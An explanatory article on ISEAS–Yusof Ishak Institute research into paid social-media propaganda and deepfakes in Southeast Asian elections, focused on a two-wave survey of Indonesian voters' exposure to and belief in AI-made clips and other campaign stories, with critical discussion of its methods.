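# ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute research on generative AI, disinformation and elections in Southeast Asia

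## The institute and its research on organised online propaganda

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS) is a research institute in Singapore that studies the politics, security and economies of Southeast Asia. Since 2020, its Media, Technology and Society Programme has examined how political actors in the region organise propaganda on social media, and more recently what generative AI adds to it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people paid to post propaganda. The programme's main evidence on AI is the ISEAS–LSI survey of Indonesian voters, conducted around the presidential election of February 2024.

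Singapore's parliament founded the institute in 1968 as the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. It was renamed in 2015 after the country's first president. ISEAS describes itself as an autonomous organisation, but its founding law, the *ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute Act 1968*, gives the government considerable influence. A minister appoints the chair, the deputy chair and twelve other trustees, and can revoke these appointments at any time. The minister may also authorise grants to the institute, which can accept gifts and set up endowment funds. ISEAS (2024) listed officials from the Prime Minister's Office and the education ministry among its trustees that April. Readers weighing an account of state propaganda in Thailand or Vietnam may want to know that a neighbouring government appoints the publisher's board, though this is not evidence that officials steer the research.

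The programme works largely through visiting fellows who hold university posts elsewhere. The events ISEAS lists have covered Russian state media in Vietnam and content moderation, and speakers have included staff from Google, Twitter and Meta. The written work differs mainly in length. *ISEAS Perspective* papers are short analyses of current events. Issues of *Trends in Southeast Asia* are longer; one on Indonesian propaganda has 27 pages and one on a Thai election has 44. Fulcrum, the institute's website, publishes brief commentaries and "long reads", some of which are adapted Perspective papers. Seminar summaries report what speakers said but usually include little about how they found it out, so they are weaker evidence. Each Perspective paper ends with a notice that ISEAS "accepts no responsibility for facts presented and views expressed" and that responsibility rests with the authors.

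### Terms and the Indonesian election

Disinformation is false content spread on purpose, while misinformation is false content spread for any reason. The ISEAS–LSI survey uses "disinformation" more narrowly, for a false story made to discredit an opponent and refuted by fact-checkers. It uses "election propaganda" for a story that has the same purpose but need not be false. An influence operation is a coordinated and often concealed effort to shape public opinion, with or without false claims. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

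On 14 February 2024 Indonesians chose a successor to President Joko Widodo, who had served the two terms the constitution allows. Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general who had twice lost to Widodo, ran with Widodo's eldest son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, ran with Muhaimin Iskandar, and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, ran with Mahfud MD. Prabowo and Gibran won outright with about 58.6 per cent of the vote, against 24.9 per cent for Anies and Muhaimin and 16.5 per cent for Ganjar and Mahfud. At ISEAS's *Hybrid Seminar on "Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia"* (2024), Prabowo's digital media coordinator, Noudhy Valdryno, later said the campaign had moved away from the combative tactics of earlier bids and towards positive messages, influencers and AI.

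### Cyber troops in Indonesia

Organised propaganda in the region predates generative AI, as does the programme's work on it. At a webinar in December 2020, the anthropologist Yatun Sastramidjaja and Wijayanto, a political researcher at Diponegoro University, presented a joint project with the Dutch institute KITLV and Drone Emprit, a company that maps conversations on social media. According to ISEAS (2020), the project studied "cyber troops", people organised, and often paid, to push political messages online. Indonesians call the ordinary members "buzzers". Three more webinars in late 2021 also covered the Philippines and Thailand, with talks on Vietnam and Malaysia.

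*Organisation and funding of social media propaganda*, by Wijayanto and Berenschot, draws on interviews with 78 Indonesian buzzers and influencers. It describes loose teams that form for one campaign and then dissolve. Content creators devise the memes and hashtags. Coordinators deal with the client, give the material to buzzers and set the hour for posting, because many accounts using one hashtag at once can push it onto Twitter's list of trending topics. A buzzer generally runs between ten and three hundred fake accounts, which takes several phones and many SIM cards. One "general's account" posts the message and the "soldier accounts" repeat it, sometimes using semi-automatic software. Influencers use their real names and have large followings, and some take money to post.

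Buzzers are usually paid by the number of accounts they run. One with 35 accounts made two to three million rupiah a month (A$190 to A$280), and a coordinator with 65 accounts under him made 13 million. An influencer received 20 million for supporting a presidential candidate. Interviewees said the money came from government officials, individual politicians and business people. Coordinators often meet the funders and can speak about them with some authority, but each claim linking the circle around a particular minister to a particular campaign comes from only one buzzer.

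Halimatusa'diyah and Adam (2024), in *Political Buzzer Networks as Threat to Indonesian Democracy*, examined how people become buzzers. Many are students. Seniors from their campus or civic organisation recruit them because they understand politics, can be trusted and cost little. The work takes an hour or two a day. A buzzer may work for two or even all of the presidential candidates at different times in the same election. Buzzers have no written contract and are solely responsible for any legal trouble. One interviewee had felt uncomfortable praising candidates he disliked, but later decided to be "realistic" about what was only a job. The paper does not give the number of interviewees, but the interviewees' monthly earnings, 2 to 3.5 million rupiah, agree well with the earlier figures.

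The effect of all this on public opinion is harder to establish. The researchers' preferred example is from 2019, when the government moved to curb the Corruption Eradication Commission, known as the KPK, and students protested. Within days Twitter filled with posts suggesting that radical Muslims had taken over the commission. The phrase "KPK and Taliban" trended, though no evidence supported the claim, and newspapers then reported on the trend. At ISEAS's *Webinar on "Building Resistive Resilience to Digital Propaganda and Disinformation"* (2021), Wijayanto attributed the newspaper coverage partly to the pressure on journalists to write whatever draws traffic. In *Cyber Troops, Online Manipulation of Public Opinion and Co-optation of Indonesia's Cybersphere*, Sastramidjaja and Wijayanto (2022) found similar campaigns supporting the government's COVID-19 reopening policy and its Omnibus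 Law on job creation, and concluded that cyber troops had drowned out the opposition.

The volume of posts is well documented, but the researchers rely on timing to argue that the posts affected opinion. Wijayanto cited a poll by the newspaper *Kompas* in which 44.9 per cent of Indonesians supported the KPK bill, while *The threat of cyber troops*, by Sastramidjaja, Berenschot and colleagues, referred to a majority who agreed that the commission needed reform. Neither result is compared with answers to the same question from before the campaign, so the effect of the hashtags cannot be separated from that of other events in those weeks. Sastramidjaja and colleagues call the impact "notoriously difficult to assess". A later article, *KPK and Taliban Cyber Troops and the Social Media Influence Operation* (2025), draws on interviews with journalists and an analysis of press coverage, which is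 the right sort of evidence for studying how the campaign moved from Twitter into the newspapers.

### Influencers and shared stories in the Philippines

Operations elsewhere reflect local politics. In an abstract for EuroSEAS's *Political influence operations through social media in SEA* (2024), Kris Ruijgrok of KITLV compared Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. Ruijgrok argued that contests between individual candidates produce scattered, short-lived teams, while operations in Thailand are more permanent and closer to the state because state institutions take part in electioneering. Janjira Sombatpoonsiri made a similar point at a 2021 webinar, saying that the Thai military targets its critics online and has outsourced some of that work to private actors. She added that nobody yet knew how effective it was (ISEAS, 2021).

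In the Philippines, influencers play a conspicuous part in organised online propaganda. Aries Arugay, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, and Fatima Gaw, a media researcher, described the trade in Fulcrum's *Like, Subscribe and Vote*. About 44,530 influencers took part in the 2022 election. Gaw's team scored them on 18 indicators, such as posting near-identical content within a short period or repeatedly sharing from the same sources, and identified 1,425 accounts with signs of covert campaigning, most of them on YouTube and TikTok. Intermediaries hired the influencers by private message or in person, without contracts, so that politicians could deny knowing about the arrangement.

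Gaw and Arugay estimate total spending at 600 million to 1.5 billion pesos (US$10.9 million to US$27 million). The range comes from a model and depends on the assumption that most influencers are paid per post, while those with over 500,000 followers receive a retainer. The indicators detect coordinated behaviour but not payment, so some enthusiastic volunteers may well look the same as paid influencers.

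Jason Cabañes, a media scholar and former visiting fellow of the programme, thinks the word "disinformation" misses much of what such people do. In Fulcrum's *"Influence Operations" in the Philippines*, he drew on two reports about the 2022 election to argue that campaigns had moved from blatant falsehoods to partisan stories that shape how people interpret events. Examples include the claims that martial law under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr. was a golden age and that mainstream experts are biased elitists. Influencers can keep such stories going without telling a checkable lie, which leaves fact-checkers little to refute. The audience may also already count fact-checkers among the biased elite.

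Cabañes and the historian Fernando Santiago interviewed Filipinos about the political content they consumed. In *Consuming Digital Disinformation*, Cabañes and Santiago (2023) trace the appeal of disinformation to "shared imaginaries", the stories and feelings a group already holds about its society, among them an old resentment of the Chinese and a wish for a strong leader. Some of the middle-class Manila residents Cabañes interviewed wanted a politician who would hold back the oligarchs; others avoided political news because it was stressful. According to ISEAS (2021), he told a 2021 webinar that such people need credible sources to check against, not lessons in fact-checking.

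Cabañes proposes answering these stories with better ones, produced at scale by newsrooms, artists, technology companies and public bodies working together. His explanation of why corrections fail is persuasive, but he gives less evidence for the remedy. He cites projects such as a video contest by the news site Rappler but does not measure what they achieved. His own interviews also limit the claim about harm. Cabañes and Santiago (2022) report in *Digital Disinformation and Anti-Chinese Resentment in the Philippines* that anti-Chinese disinformation did not shift people's political positions, though it could reinforce racism.

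### Two elections compared

Arugay and Mendoza (2024) give disinformation a larger part in the outcome of the 2022 election. They argue that it benefited Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, who won more than half the vote, and cite the fact-checking group VERA Files, which found that his rival Leni Robredo was its biggest target. They attribute the country's vulnerability to heavy social media use and to the legacy of Rodrigo Duterte, whose 2016 campaign mobilised the first "troll farms" and who, as president, taught his followers to distrust the press. The Marcos family had been posting regular content since 2016, while fact-checking gained public attention only near the end of the campaign. This account is plausible, but Arugay and Mendoza do not estimate how many votes disinformation changed, and Marcos also had Duterte's popular daughter Sara as his running mate.

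Surachanee Sriyai, a Thai researcher and visiting fellow, told the August 2024 seminar that misinformation had spread only to a limited extent in Thailand's 2023 election. She credited strict electoral laws and the high stakes for the parties. She and Arugay had explained in Fulcrum's *From Likes to Lies* that a Thai politician who campaigns with disinformation risks a fine of up to 200,000 baht (US$5,722), prison and disqualification, so most avoided doing so openly. The Philippines had no comparable rules in 2022.

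Yet the same commentary called disinformation "rampant" in both countries. Its best Thai example, which no campaign law could easily cover, is a rumour on the messaging app Line that the Move Forward Party would abolish the pensions of civil servants and soldiers. The party blamed cyber troops linked to the military. Rappler's *Misinformation, disinformation surrounded Thailand 2023 election* cites a count by Rocket Media Lab, a data company, of at least 70 cases of misinformation between election day and late August. Since the count starts on polling day, it does not contradict Sriyai on the campaign, but it does suggest that the parties' restraint did not extend to everyone else. Her larger study, *Online Campaign Narratives in Thailand's 2023 General Election* (Sriyai 2024), has a similar limit, as it analysed over 2,500 posts by the major parties, which are the posts most exposed to a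 threat of disqualification.

Sriyai and Kwanyou (2024) used a national survey of 1,225 Thais, who rated how true invented news posts seemed and how likely they would be to share them. On a scale from 0 to 5, the 357 members of online political support groups averaged 3.34 for belief and 3.31 for sharing, compared with 3.14 and 2.82 for everyone else. The gap in belief is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the gap in sharing is twice that. Sriyai and Kwanyou suggest that members share posts they doubt in order to stay in good standing with the group. They largely concede that the survey cannot establish whether membership makes people more credulous or whether credulous people are more likely to join.

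### AI and the market for propaganda

Generative AI was a small part of this research until recently. At the 2024 seminar, Nuurrianti Jalli, who studied Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, called AI-related misinformation an emerging problem that did not yet dominate. The Philippine midterm elections of May 2025 fit that description. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race*, counted 35 altered pieces of content that a fact-checking coalition had flagged during the campaign. Eleven of them probably involved deepfakes, and the rest were simpler edits. Arugay (2025), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, introduced a roundtable on the vote in the institute's journal, *Contemporary Southeast Asia*.

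That June, according to PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc., had used ChatGPT to mass-produce Facebook and TikTok comments praising President Marcos and attacking the Dutertes, by then his enemies. Buzzers ordinarily do this work, but AI makes it much cheaper. The campaign did not obviously succeed, since a Pulse Asia survey later that year found trust in Marcos falling sharply and trust in Duterte recovering.

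In March 2026 the programme shifted its attention from the people who write falsehoods to the businesses that make them profitable. Hanken's *Keystone Webinar at Media Technology and Society (MTS) program* (2026) records a talk by Carlos Diaz Ruiz, a marketing scholar, on disinformation as a product of the market and on the threat from agentic AI, software that carries out a chain of tasks by itself, in digital advertising. Beltsazar Krisetya, an Indonesian policy researcher, then discussed how far Southeast Asian governments regulate the advertising supply chains that help to sustain disinformation.

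AI agents could also run much of a propaganda campaign. Software can now write to a daily theme, operate dozens of accounts and time posts to a hashtag, although the accounts still need phone numbers and the client still needs someone to trust. One of the Indonesian researchers' main conclusions was that cyber troops deepen inequality because only the rich and powerful can afford them. Cheap agents would weaken that conclusion by making the same tools available to many more people.

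## The survey of Indonesian voters' reactions to deepfakes

ISEAS was already surveying Indonesian voters in early 2024 when a few fake recordings went viral, so it could check whether voters had come across the recordings and whether they believed them. Muhtadi and Wihardja reported the results that July in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024), which examines whether voters' preferred candidate affects which deepfakes they encounter and which they believe.

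They use two terms for this. Selective exposure is the tendency of loyal supporters to seek out content that fits their view of a candidate and avoid the rest. Selective belief is the tendency to accept or reject a claim depending on which candidate it helps. Supporters are loyal to a person rather than a party, since few Indonesians identify strongly with a party.

### The interviews and the clips

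ISEAS ran the survey with the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers met respondents face to face in two waves. The first ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, ending the day before the official campaign opened. The second ran from 2 to 9 February 2024, in the campaign's closing days, and ended five days before the vote, though Muhtadi and Wihardja sometimes describe it as coming after the campaign. Each wave had 2,020 respondents, and 1,919 people took part in both. The survey team chose villages at random across 34 provinces and then selected eligible voters within them.

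The design suits its purpose. The survey lost only 5 per cent of its sample between waves, which is unusual, and interviewing in person reaches the roughly one-third of Indonesians who had no internet access in 2022, whom an online panel would miss. Both interviews took about 45 minutes and covered voting intentions, media use and political rumours. In the second wave, the interviewers also played deepfakes and asked everyone whether they had seen each video before and whether the event in it had really happened.

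One clip purports to record a conversation between Anies and Surya Paloh, chairman of the National Democratic Party (Nasdem), which backed Anies's candidacy. The voice presented as Paloh's complains that Anies is always at the bottom of the polls and that the party leaders have a headache, and the voice presented as Anies's replies that he has tried his best. Rayda (2024) reports in *Indonesia Elections 2024* that the clip surfaced in late January and that experts found the voices close to the real ones but the phrasing out of character. On 23 January, Anies warned a rally that AI could now produce recordings that seem real. Muhtadi and Wihardja suppose that the clip's makers wanted to portray Anies as Paloh's puppet.

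The other main clip shows Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, a language he does not speak. The footage comes from a speech he gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry on 2 November 2023. By a week later, the altered version was on TikTok with a caption insisting that he could speak Arabic without the help of AI. Diskominfo Jateng's *Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023), the Central Java government's daily list of hoaxes, had marked it as fake by then. A similar clip of Anies appeared the same month. Such clips make their subjects look good to Muslim voters, and an election law expert told Rayda that Indonesian law was not yet equipped for fakes that don't attack anyone.

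Interviewers also asked about a deepfake video of Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008. In it he urges people to vote for Golkar, the party he founded. Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted it in early January, and it drew at least 4.5 million views, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. In a report carried by ABC17 News, Aksa said the aim was to remind people how important their votes were.

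### How many people saw and believed them

The answers for the two main clips were as follows, as percentages of all respondents.

| | Paloh scolding Anies | Prabowo speaking Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the clip before | 23.2 | 18.6 |
| Believed the event happened | 17.6 | 28.2 |
| Thought it doubtful | 68.4 | 60.4 |
| Did not know or gave no answer on belief | 14.0 | 11.4 |

Nuurrianti Jalli and Wihardja report in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that 14.5 per cent thought the speech in the Suharto video was authentic. Some of them may have taken it for archive footage, since Suharto did campaign for Golkar when he was alive.

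Muhtadi and Wihardja summarise the figures for the two main clips as "Low Exposure, Low Impact". This summary is a little hasty, because 23.2 per cent of some 204 million eligible voters is about 47 million people, a large audience for a clip that had been circulating for around two weeks. The true figure could well be lower, since people who have just watched a video may claim to recognise it when they only remember news about it or, with the Arabic speech, the similar clip of Anies. The interviewers could have measured how often respondents make this mistake by playing a clip that had never circulated, but they did not.

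The survey asked all respondents whether they believed the Arabic speech, including the four in five who were watching it for the first time, which is how more people could believe it than had seen it before. The belief figures therefore measure reactions to a video played by an interviewer, not how many people the clips deceived during the campaign. The figures also do not show why belief in the Arabic speech was ten points higher than belief in the leaked quarrel. The two clips differ in target, tone and age, and a public speech may be easier to believe than a leaked quarrel.

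### Support for a candidate as a predictor

To test for selective exposure and belief, Muhtadi and Wihardja used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors together relate to a yes-or-no outcome. Respondents had scored their likelihood of voting for each presidential pair from 0 to 10. If *p* is the probability that a person believes a clip, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × (Anies score) + *b*₂ × (Prabowo score) + *b*₃ × (Ganjar score) + controls

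where the controls are gender, age group, income, education and religion. A second version replaces belief with having seen the clip. The calculation also allows for the likelihood that people in the same village resemble one another. Each pair has its own score, and voters could be warm towards several: the averages in November were 6.8 for Prabowo, 5.6 for Ganjar and 5.4 for Anies. An "Anies supporter" in these results is thus someone who gave Anies a higher score than another person with the same profile and the same scores for his rivals.

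The odds of belief are *p* / (1 − *p*). The regression yields an odds ratio for each score, which is the number by which the odds are multiplied when the score rises by one point. A ratio of 1 means no relationship, and a ratio below 1 means that belief falls as support rises. If the ratio for Anies and the Paloh clip were 0.93, for example, five more points of support would multiply the odds by 0.93 five times, lowering the belief rate from 17.6 per cent (odds of 0.214) to about 12.9 per cent (odds of 0.149). This ratio is invented because Muhtadi and Wihardja published their estimates only as points on charts, with axes from 0.8 to 1.2. Readers can see the direction and rough size of each result, but not its exact value.

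The main analysis uses support scores from November and reactions from February to rule out reverse causation, in which a clip changes a voter's preference instead of the preference affecting how the voter sees the clip. This works well for the Paloh recording, which surfaced two months after the first interviews. It works less well for the Arabic speech, which was on TikTok more than a week before those interviews began. Some respondents, though probably few, could have seen it, warmed to Prabowo and then given him a higher score in November.

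### What the regressions found

There are twelve possible relationships between inclination to vote for each of the three candidates and having seen or believed each of the two clips. Only two are statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. People more inclined to vote for Ganjar were less likely to have seen Prabowo's Arabic speech, and people more inclined to vote for Anies were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him.

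Support for a candidate did not significantly predict whether respondents had seen the Paloh clip. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar tended to disbelieve the Arabic speech, but this result was significant only at the 85 per cent level, meaning that a pattern that strong could appear by chance in up to 15 of 100 samples if no relationship existed. Prabowo's own supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Respondents who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than those who had not finished primary school.

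These results call for some caution because there were twelve tests. If support made no difference in any of them and the tests were independent, two or more would still pass the threshold about one time in eight. The Anies result deserves more confidence because Muhtadi and Wihardja had predicted it and because respondents reacted to ordinary propaganda in much the same partisan way. The result on Ganjar's supporters has less corroboration. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that these voters, who lean towards pluralist rather than Islamic politics, move in different social circles from the clip's intended Muslim audience. That is plausible, but a TikTok feed that shows religious content to people who already watch it would produce the same gap, even if no voters avoided such content.

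The results are also more one-sided than the paper's conclusion implies. Muhtadi and Wihardja had expected supporters of Anies's rivals to be more likely to believe the clip that embarrassed him, and Prabowo's supporters to be more likely to believe the clip that flattered him. Neither effect appears in the main analysis. Instead, voters were less likely to believe a clip that harmed their own candidate, and perhaps less likely to believe one that helped a rival. Jalli and Wihardja nonetheless write in Fulcrum that people are more likely to encounter and believe deepfakes that favour their own candidate. The publisher's summary of *Disinformation and Election Propaganda*, a longer report on the survey by Wihardja, Muhtadi and Lee, goes further and says people accept "only" information that agrees with their existing views. That overstates the finding, which was a modest change in the odds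 of believing a clip for each point of support.

Muhtadi and Wihardja find the missing half of the pattern when they replace the November scores with those from February. Prabowo's supporters are then more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic speech, while Anies's supporters are less likely to believe either clip. All these results are significant at the 95 per cent level. Muhtadi and Wihardja say this check strengthens their case, and it may, because a preference stated in February better reflects what a voter thinks then. But using the February scores removes the protection against reverse causation, which was the reason for interviewing people twice. A voter won over by the Arabic speech would now count as a Prabowo supporter who believed it.

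Two further checks took media use into account. Internet users were more likely to have seen the clips but no more likely to believe them. The weak results on belief in the Arabic speech were no longer significant even at the 85 per cent level when the model included use of TikTok for election news, though the estimates remained in the same direction.

### Bias, knowledge and doubt

Muhtadi and Wihardja attribute the partisan differences to confirmation bias and echo chambers, with people trusting what comes from their own side and scrutinising what comes from outside it. The interviewers played the clips to everyone, so the gap in belief cannot arise merely because some voters had never come across them, but it could arise from what voters had heard about them. Anies had publicly warned about AI recordings more than a week before the second wave, and his supporters were the most likely to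 have heard him. If they doubted the clip because they knew of his warning, their doubt came from being well informed and not necessarily from bias.

Psychologists have long debated how much of partisan belief comes from information and how much from motivation. A study by the social psychologist Tyler Hubeny, described in the Association for Psychological Science article *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, found that belief depends on more than the facts people encounter. The Indonesian survey could have helped separate the effects of information and motivation by asking respondents whether they had heard that a clip was fake.

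Some partisans may also call a clip doubtful out of loyalty, regardless of what they privately think, which researchers call expressive responding. Northwestern University's *New Study on Election Misinformation by CCPP Director Erik Nisbet* describes an American project that tested for this with eight rounds of interviews around the 2020 election. The ISEAS–LSI survey has no comparable check.

The interviewers played no genuine clip, which is a more serious gap. Respondents could answer that an event had happened, that it was doubtful, or that they did not know. Someone who distrusts all political videos would call both fakes doubtful and appear good at spotting them. A survey needs both real and fake clips to measure whether people can tell them apart. If 30 per cent of respondents had believed a real recording of a speech by Prabowo, the 28.2 per cent who believed the fake one would suggest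 almost no ability to detect it, whereas 80 per cent believing the real one would suggest that respondents were quite discerning.

The interviewers also warned respondents that some of the other political stories in the questionnaire were false. This was honest, but if the warning came before the videos, it would have encouraged respondents to doubt the videos too.

In Fulcrum, however, Jalli and Wihardja report that 60 to 75 per cent of respondents "could identify" deepfakes, and infer that AI-made content was still rather rudimentary. They appear to count doubt as detection, since 60.4 per cent of respondents found one of the two main clips doubtful and 68.4 per cent the other. These answers do not show that the clips were crude, though the experts' comments on the Paloh recording suggest they may well have been.

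### The 2019 survey and newer deepfakes

The idea of selective belief comes from a study of an earlier election. In *Selective Belief* (2021), Neyazi and Muhtadi analysed interviews with 1,820 Indonesians in March 2019, when Prabowo was running against Widodo. They tested five stories, none of which depended on AI. Four were aimed at Widodo, including claims that he was a communist and that seven containers of ballots already marked for him had arrived from China. The fifth was that Prabowo had been involved in the kidnapping of democracy activists in 1997 and 1998. This is an awkward choice for a study of misinformation, since Neyazi and Muhtadi write that such accusations ended his military career.

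Partisanship predicted belief more clearly in 2019 than for the deepfakes. Widodo's supporters were significantly less likely to believe three of the four stories against him. For the communist claim, each extra point of support lowered the odds of belief by about 27 per cent. (The published table labels its figures odds ratios, but some are negative, which an odds ratio cannot be. They must be logarithms, and the 27 per cent comes from converting them.) Prabowo's supporters were more likely to believe two of the stories, a partisan effect that the main deepfake analysis did not find. A race between two candidates may explain part of this, since anything that hurts one helps the other.

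The 2019 study has other weaknesses. It surveyed respondents only once, so it could not separate the effect of partisanship on belief from the reverse effect. For four of the five stories, only people who had already heard the claim said whether they believed it. The models also included political use of social media, and fewer than 800 respondents had answered questions about that. Judging by the fit statistics in the table, the result on the communist claim rests on about 230 people. Muhtadi and Wihardja improved on this design by interviewing the same voters twice and playing the clips to all of them.

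The researchers suggest that deepfakes produced weaker partisan effects than ordinary stories because the technology was still crude. This makes some sense, since voters of every camp can reject a recording simply because it sounds wrong. If it sounds convincing, they have to judge whether the event is likely, and that judgment is more open to partisan bias. But two clips are too few to test the idea, and a fake good enough to convince everyone would produce no partisan gap.

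Deepfakes were not the main use of AI in the campaign. Prabowo's team used it to portray him, a 72-year-old former general, as a chubby cartoon character on banners and T-shirts. The team also offered supporters a tool that made pictures of them posing with the candidates. Jalli and Wihardja think the effect of such images on voters is harder to judge than that of a deepfake. Ismail Fahmi, a social media analyst, told Rayda that people liked the cartoon at first, but that the mood soured once they saw Prabowo lose his temper in the debates. Survey questions about whether an event "really took place" cannot measure this kind of influence, because voters can tell that a cartoon is not a recording.

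The clips date from late 2023 and early 2024, and AI-made video and voices have improved greatly since, so the belief rates are a poor guide to how voters would react to a fake made today. Deepfakes of Prabowo continued to appear after the election. In November 2024, a deepfake on Instagram showed him asking who had not yet received aid from him. According to MyInd's *Indonesian President's deepfake address* (2025), the scammers told victims to contact a WhatsApp number and pay an "administrative fee" starting at about 250,000 rupiah, and they deceived people in 20 provinces.

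## What swayed Indonesian voters, and a comparison with Singapore

Each of the two main deepfakes reached roughly a fifth of Indonesian voters. The ISEAS–LSI interviewers also asked which media people followed and trusted, which political stories they had heard, and whether they changed their minds during the campaign. From these answers, Wihardja and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some propaganda stories influenced votes, but only among people who had no firm allegiance and came to believe the stories.

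### News and trust

In November 2023, nearly 45 per cent of respondents got election news from television at least three or four days a week, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s 2024 Presidential Campaigns* (2024). Conversations with family, friends and co-workers came next at 34 per cent, followed by WhatsApp at 21 per cent and YouTube at 20 per cent. When asked which sources had best helped them get to know the candidates, 64 per cent put banners and billboards in their top three, while only 9 per cent chose TikTok.

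Television also led among 15- to 24-year-olds that month, with 34 per cent compared with 30 per cent for TikTok and Instagram. Wihardja and colleagues, however, rank TikTok first for this age group, followed by WhatsApp, television and Instagram. Young people may have moved to TikTok as the campaign went on, but television's earlier lead was small enough to be due to chance in a group of perhaps 400 respondents.

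The ranking of sources by trust was different. In November, 45 per cent named conversations with people close to them among their most trusted sources, and 39 per cent named television. TikTok ranked tenth of fifteen sources for trust in the 2025 report, even among the young. Wihardja and colleagues take this as a sign that Indonesians are fairly resilient to false content online. That reading is generous, because people can distrust a platform and still be poor at spotting what is false on it, and the friends and relatives they trust may be repeating something from TikTok.

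Television and social media also overlap. Carol Soon, a media researcher at the National University of Singapore, and Wihardja report in an article for 360info that about half of the Indonesian respondents watched the presidential debates in full, while 60 per cent watched only clips afterwards. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some respondents must be in both groups, but many voters evidently saw the debates through clips that other people had chosen.

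### Stories not made with AI

Interviewers asked about seven stories that circulated without AI, three of them disinformation in the survey's narrow sense and four election propaganda. Muhtadi and Wihardja ran the same regressions on these stories as on the deepfakes and found the following significant results for belief.

| Story | Type | More likely to believe it | Less likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
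| Anies took money in a telecoms corruption case | Disinformation | – | Anies supporters |
| Gibran bought a fake Australian degree with state funds | Disinformation | Anies supporters | – |
| The Communist Party was preparing Ganjar for the presidency | Disinformation | – | Ganjar supporters |
| Anies is the father of identity politics and close to radical Islamic groups | Propaganda | – | Anies supporters |
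| Nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run | Propaganda | Anies supporters | Prabowo supporters |
| Ganjar would be a puppet of Megawati, his party's leader | Propaganda | Anies supporters | Ganjar supporters |
| Organised fraud was helping Prabowo win in one round | Propaganda | Anies supporters | – |

Seven stories and three candidates give 21 possible relationships between supporting a candidate and believing a story. Nine are significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and all nine are in the partisan direction. This is much stronger evidence of selective belief than the deepfake results. The evidence for selective exposure is again weak, with only two of 21 results significant. Only Anies's supporters were more likely to believe attacks on rivals, while supporters of all three candidates were less likely to believe at least one attack on their own candidate.

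The best-known story was that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that allowed Gibran, whose uncle was then chief justice, to stand for vice-president. Muhtadi and Wihardja report that 48 per cent of respondents had heard this and 31 per cent believed it. In the November wave, according to Fulcrum, 41 per cent of Anies's supporters believed it, compared with 27 per cent of Ganjar's and 19 per cent of Prabowo's. Weighting those camps by size gives about 39 per cent who had heard the story in November and 26 per cent who believed it. If the higher totals come from February, as they appear to, both awareness of the story and belief in it rose during the campaign.

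Prabowo's support grew over the same weeks, so the story did not stop him, though he might have gained more without it. The invented stories had reached fewer people. In November, no more than 22 per cent of respondents had heard any given fake news item that interviewers asked about, and fewer than 10 per cent believed it.

### The voters who changed their minds

Lau and Wihardja (2024), in *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election*, looked at what they call swing voters, the 602 of 1,919 people interviewed twice whose answers changed between November and February. About three-quarters of them had named a candidate pair in November, so most were not undecided at that point.

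Of the 602 switchers, 54.1 per cent ended with Prabowo. They were no more likely to choose him than the whole sample, 54.6 per cent of whom chose him in February. The effect of switching on his support depended on the balance between those who joined him and those who left, which can be worked out from Lau and Wihardja's figures.

| November or February alternative | Moved to Prabowo | Left Prabowo | Net gain |
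|---|---|---|---|
| Ganjar | 144 | 43 | +101 |
| Undecided | 64 | 16 | +48 |
| Don't know or no answer | 23 | 2 | +21 |
| Anies | 95 | 92 | +3 |
| Total | 326 | 153 | +173 |

These gains took Prabowo from about 46 per cent of the sample to 55, past the majority he needed to avoid a second round. More than half of the net gain came from Ganjar. Prabowo and Anies swapped almost equal numbers of voters, and some of this switching may be noise, since people with weak preferences can give different answers on different days.

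Lau and Wihardja attribute Ganjar's losses to a campaign that failed to stand out and to loyal admirers of President Widodo, who followed his son Gibran to Prabowo's side. But the November questionnaire already listed Gibran as Prabowo's running mate, so his nomination alone cannot explain a shift that came afterwards. Ganjar's team also began attacking Widodo during the campaign. Lau and Wihardja consider this counterproductive, citing earlier work by Muhtadi and Kennedy Muslim.

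They then tested whether the switchers had also changed their opinions of the candidates. Respondents had rated each pair's personality and policies from 1 to 5 in both waves. Forty per cent of the switchers raised their rating of Prabowo's policies, compared with 31 per cent for Anies's and 27 per cent for Ganjar's. Opinions of Prabowo's personality moved less, with 32 per cent of switchers rating it higher than before and 22 per cent lower.

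In the regressions, switchers were more likely to choose Prabowo if they had come to like his personality and policies more and Anies's less. The reverse held for those who chose Anies. For Ganjar, only a better opinion of his policies mattered. Lau and Wihardja had expected better-educated voters to give policy more weight, but found no sign of it. They suspect that candidates simplified their platforms to reach more people, and cite Prabowo's promise of free school meals as a policy anyone could grasp.

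Because this analysis includes only people who switched, it can help explain which pair they chose, but not why they switched when others with similar opinions did not. Liking a candidate more also does little to explain an intention to vote for him, because the two are so similar.

### Did changed beliefs move votes?

The 2025 report defines swing voters differently, as people who were undecided at first or were not staunch supporters of any candidate pair. Wihardja and colleagues found that a change in whether these voters believed a "conspicuous" propaganda story swayed their vote, but a change in whether they had heard a story did not.

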